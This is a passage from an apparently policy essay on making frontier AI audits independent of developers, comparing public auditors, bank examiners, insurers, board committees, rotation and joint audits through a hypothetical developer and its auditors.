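1. Decide how critical the audit is. If the risk is severe or uncertain, or the audit requires sensitive information, the company shouldn't select the auditor.
2. Ask who has the necessary staff, skills and access, or could acquire them efficiently. A large number of routine audits favours private firms.
3. Choose the type of auditor that fits both answers: a public body, a private auditor appointed by a public body, an auditor selected by the company, or the company's own staff.

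For AI, this rule would mean that public bodies take part directly in tests of critical risks that require access to a model's internals. Private auditors under public oversight could examine a developer's governance and most of its security, and run standard tests that need only the model's output. If Larkfield's model might help someone build a weapon, a government team would examine its internals, while Tern could check whether Larkfield followed its own procedure for reporting incidents. Limits on dismissal would still matter for Tern's work, but Larkfield would have no contract with the government team and so could not dismiss it.

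Stein and colleagues think that an auditor appointed by a public body has a reason to do good work, to win the next appointment. They add that many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of interest, such as consulting work. They compared how regimes divide the work but didn't measure how well each regime performs, so their comparison supports their rule less strongly than a trial like Gujarat's would.

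Public auditors can also miss important problems without any pressure from a company. Raji and colleagues point out that the US standards agency, NIST, regularly tested facial recognition systems but for years didn't measure differences between demographic groups. Some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. NIST began measuring these differences only after outside researchers published the Gender Shades audit. A public body should therefore add to outside scrutiny rather than replace it.

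Staffing may be the largest obstacle. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in the United States or the EU might need hundreds of people for AI auditing, and up to a dozen to collect evidence on a single threat. They based this on a US industry worth $25 billion in 2024, so the number could well be higher now. A staff of 300 would cost $90 million a year, assuming $300,000 per person including overheads, and leading developers could easily cover that through a levy. Keeping the staff would be harder. According to The Next Web, Berger noted that the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes have struggled to retain people, and developers can offer far higher pay. Stein and colleagues suggest that public bodies keep a pool of accredited outside experts for busy periods.

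Those experts might need security clearances to see the inside of a powerful model. This would shrink the pool further, exclude many foreigners, and give the agency that grants clearances a veto over auditors. Technical methods could reduce the need for clearances. In August 2026, AVERI, an auditing institute, tested Google's Gemini without showing Google its questions or seeing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model works. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the results, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The test still depended partly on trusting Google, and the method doesn't help an auditor who needs to interview staff or study the model's internals. But when a test needs only the model's answers to questions, the method would let a public body assign an auditor that the developer wouldn't trust with its secrets.

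### The comparison with bank examiners

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives banking as a precedent for embedded evaluators, but bank examiners work for the regulator and have legal powers that an invited evaluator lacks. At a national bank in the United States, examiners can examine all of the bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. If the bank refuses to hand over a record, the regulator can order it to. If Anthropic refuses METR a record that their agreement doesn't cover, METR can tell the public that it didn't see the record, but it can't make Anthropic hand it over.

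Bank regulators also decide when an examination takes place, whereas in an AI pilot the developer usually sets the dates. In May 2026, US regulators delayed some cybersecurity examinations to give banks time to understand what Anthropic's Mythos model could do, according to Claims Journal's *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (2026).

Examiners with legal powers can still lose their jobs after an unwelcome finding. In 2012, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York fired Carmen Segarra, an examiner it had assigned to Goldman Sachs. Segarra said she was fired for refusing to change her conclusion that the bank lacked an adequate policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit without a trial. Whoever was right, the dispute shows that public employers may also need limits on firing examiners. A US bank can also sometimes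 replace its main regulator by changing the type of licence it holds, though this is slow and expensive.

A law could make the comparison with banking more accurate. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation on advanced AI. If the law only required Larkfield to have an evaluator, Larkfield could still choose a lenient one. To resemble banking, the law would have to let a public body appoint the evaluators and give the evaluators a right to see records. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, similarly asks who would audit the compulsory risk reports Amodei proposes and who would decide whether they were good enough.

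Building such a system would take time. Tahyar (2025), a lawyer who represents financial institutions, told a House committee that formal bank examination in the United States is older than federal deposit insurance, which dates from the 1930s. AI regulators would start with far less experience, so invited evaluators will probably do most of this work for some years even if Congress acts soon.

### Insurers and board committees

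An insurer that pays for a developer's accidents has a reason to want an honest audit. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers offer much lower premiums to developers that accept credible assessments. The insurer could also choose the auditor. Larkfield could then replace Tern only by persuading the insurer or switching to another, and a new insurer would probably want to know why Larkfield had left the old one.

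An insurer has no direct financial interest in losses above its policy limit. If a policy covers $1 billion and an accident causes $100 billion of harm, the insurer bears 1% of the loss and has little reason to pay for an audit of the most extreme risks. It also cares only about harm for which the developer is legally responsible, which is why Koivula and Tlaie think insurance would need the support of strong liability laws. Letting insurers choose the auditor therefore seems better suited to common, moderate losses than to catastrophes.

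A committee of independent board members is the easiest of these designs to introduce because a developer can set one up without a new law or help from competitors. The committee would choose the auditor, approve its fee and decide whether to renew its contract, so managers who wanted to release a model could no longer replace Tern on their own. But the committee's members owe duties to the company, and those who often side with the auditor may not stay on the board for long. US audit committees have similar powers, and Lennox's results suggest that these committees discouraged opinion shopping but did not stop it. OpenAI could partly adopt this design by giving its Safety and Security Committee, which hears Transluce's complaints, the power to appoint and keep assessors.

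### Rotation and joint audits

Under compulsory rotation, an auditor can't hope to keep a client indefinitely, but the developer still chooses the successor. Raji and colleagues report mixed evidence on rotation. A study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient at places they had inspected before. Another found few benefits from rotating the partner in charge of a financial audit, though companies corrected their accounts more often in the two years after a change. New people seem to notice some things their predecessors missed.

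Rotation would be more useful if someone other than the developer chose the successor. Koivula and Tlaie's fund would rotate assessors after a set period, and Larkfield couldn't use the rotation to find a more lenient one. A fund could also keep the same organisation and rotate its individual staff, which would preserve more of the organisation's knowledge.

In a joint audit, two auditors work on the same question at the same time, and both have to agree before the developer can claim a pass. Suppose, as before, that each auditor passes an unsafe system 20% of the time and a safe one 90% of the time, and that their errors are independent. Both would pass an unsafe system only 4% of the time, but both would pass a safe one only 81% of the time. The developer would therefore face more false alarms, and would have to pay for two audits. The benefit would be smaller if the auditors shared blind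 spots, or if each did less work because it relied on the other.

Joint audits also make replacement less disruptive. If the two contracts end in different years, one auditor always knows the company and has seen the earlier findings. If Larkfield let Tern go, Plover could still tell readers that Tern's concerns remained unresolved. ITPro reports that Anthropic expects leading developers to work with several evaluators at once, but that won't be a joint audit if each evaluator studies a different question.

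Even before any law required it, developers could agree to a joint audit in which someone else appoints one of the two auditors. Larkfield, for example, could choose one auditor for its expertise while a pooled fund chose and paid the other, and both would publish their conclusions. Larkfield would keep some control over who handled its most sensitive information. It could still replace the auditor it had chosen, but a more lenient replacement would have to publish its report alongside one by an auditor that Larkfield couldn't dismiss.
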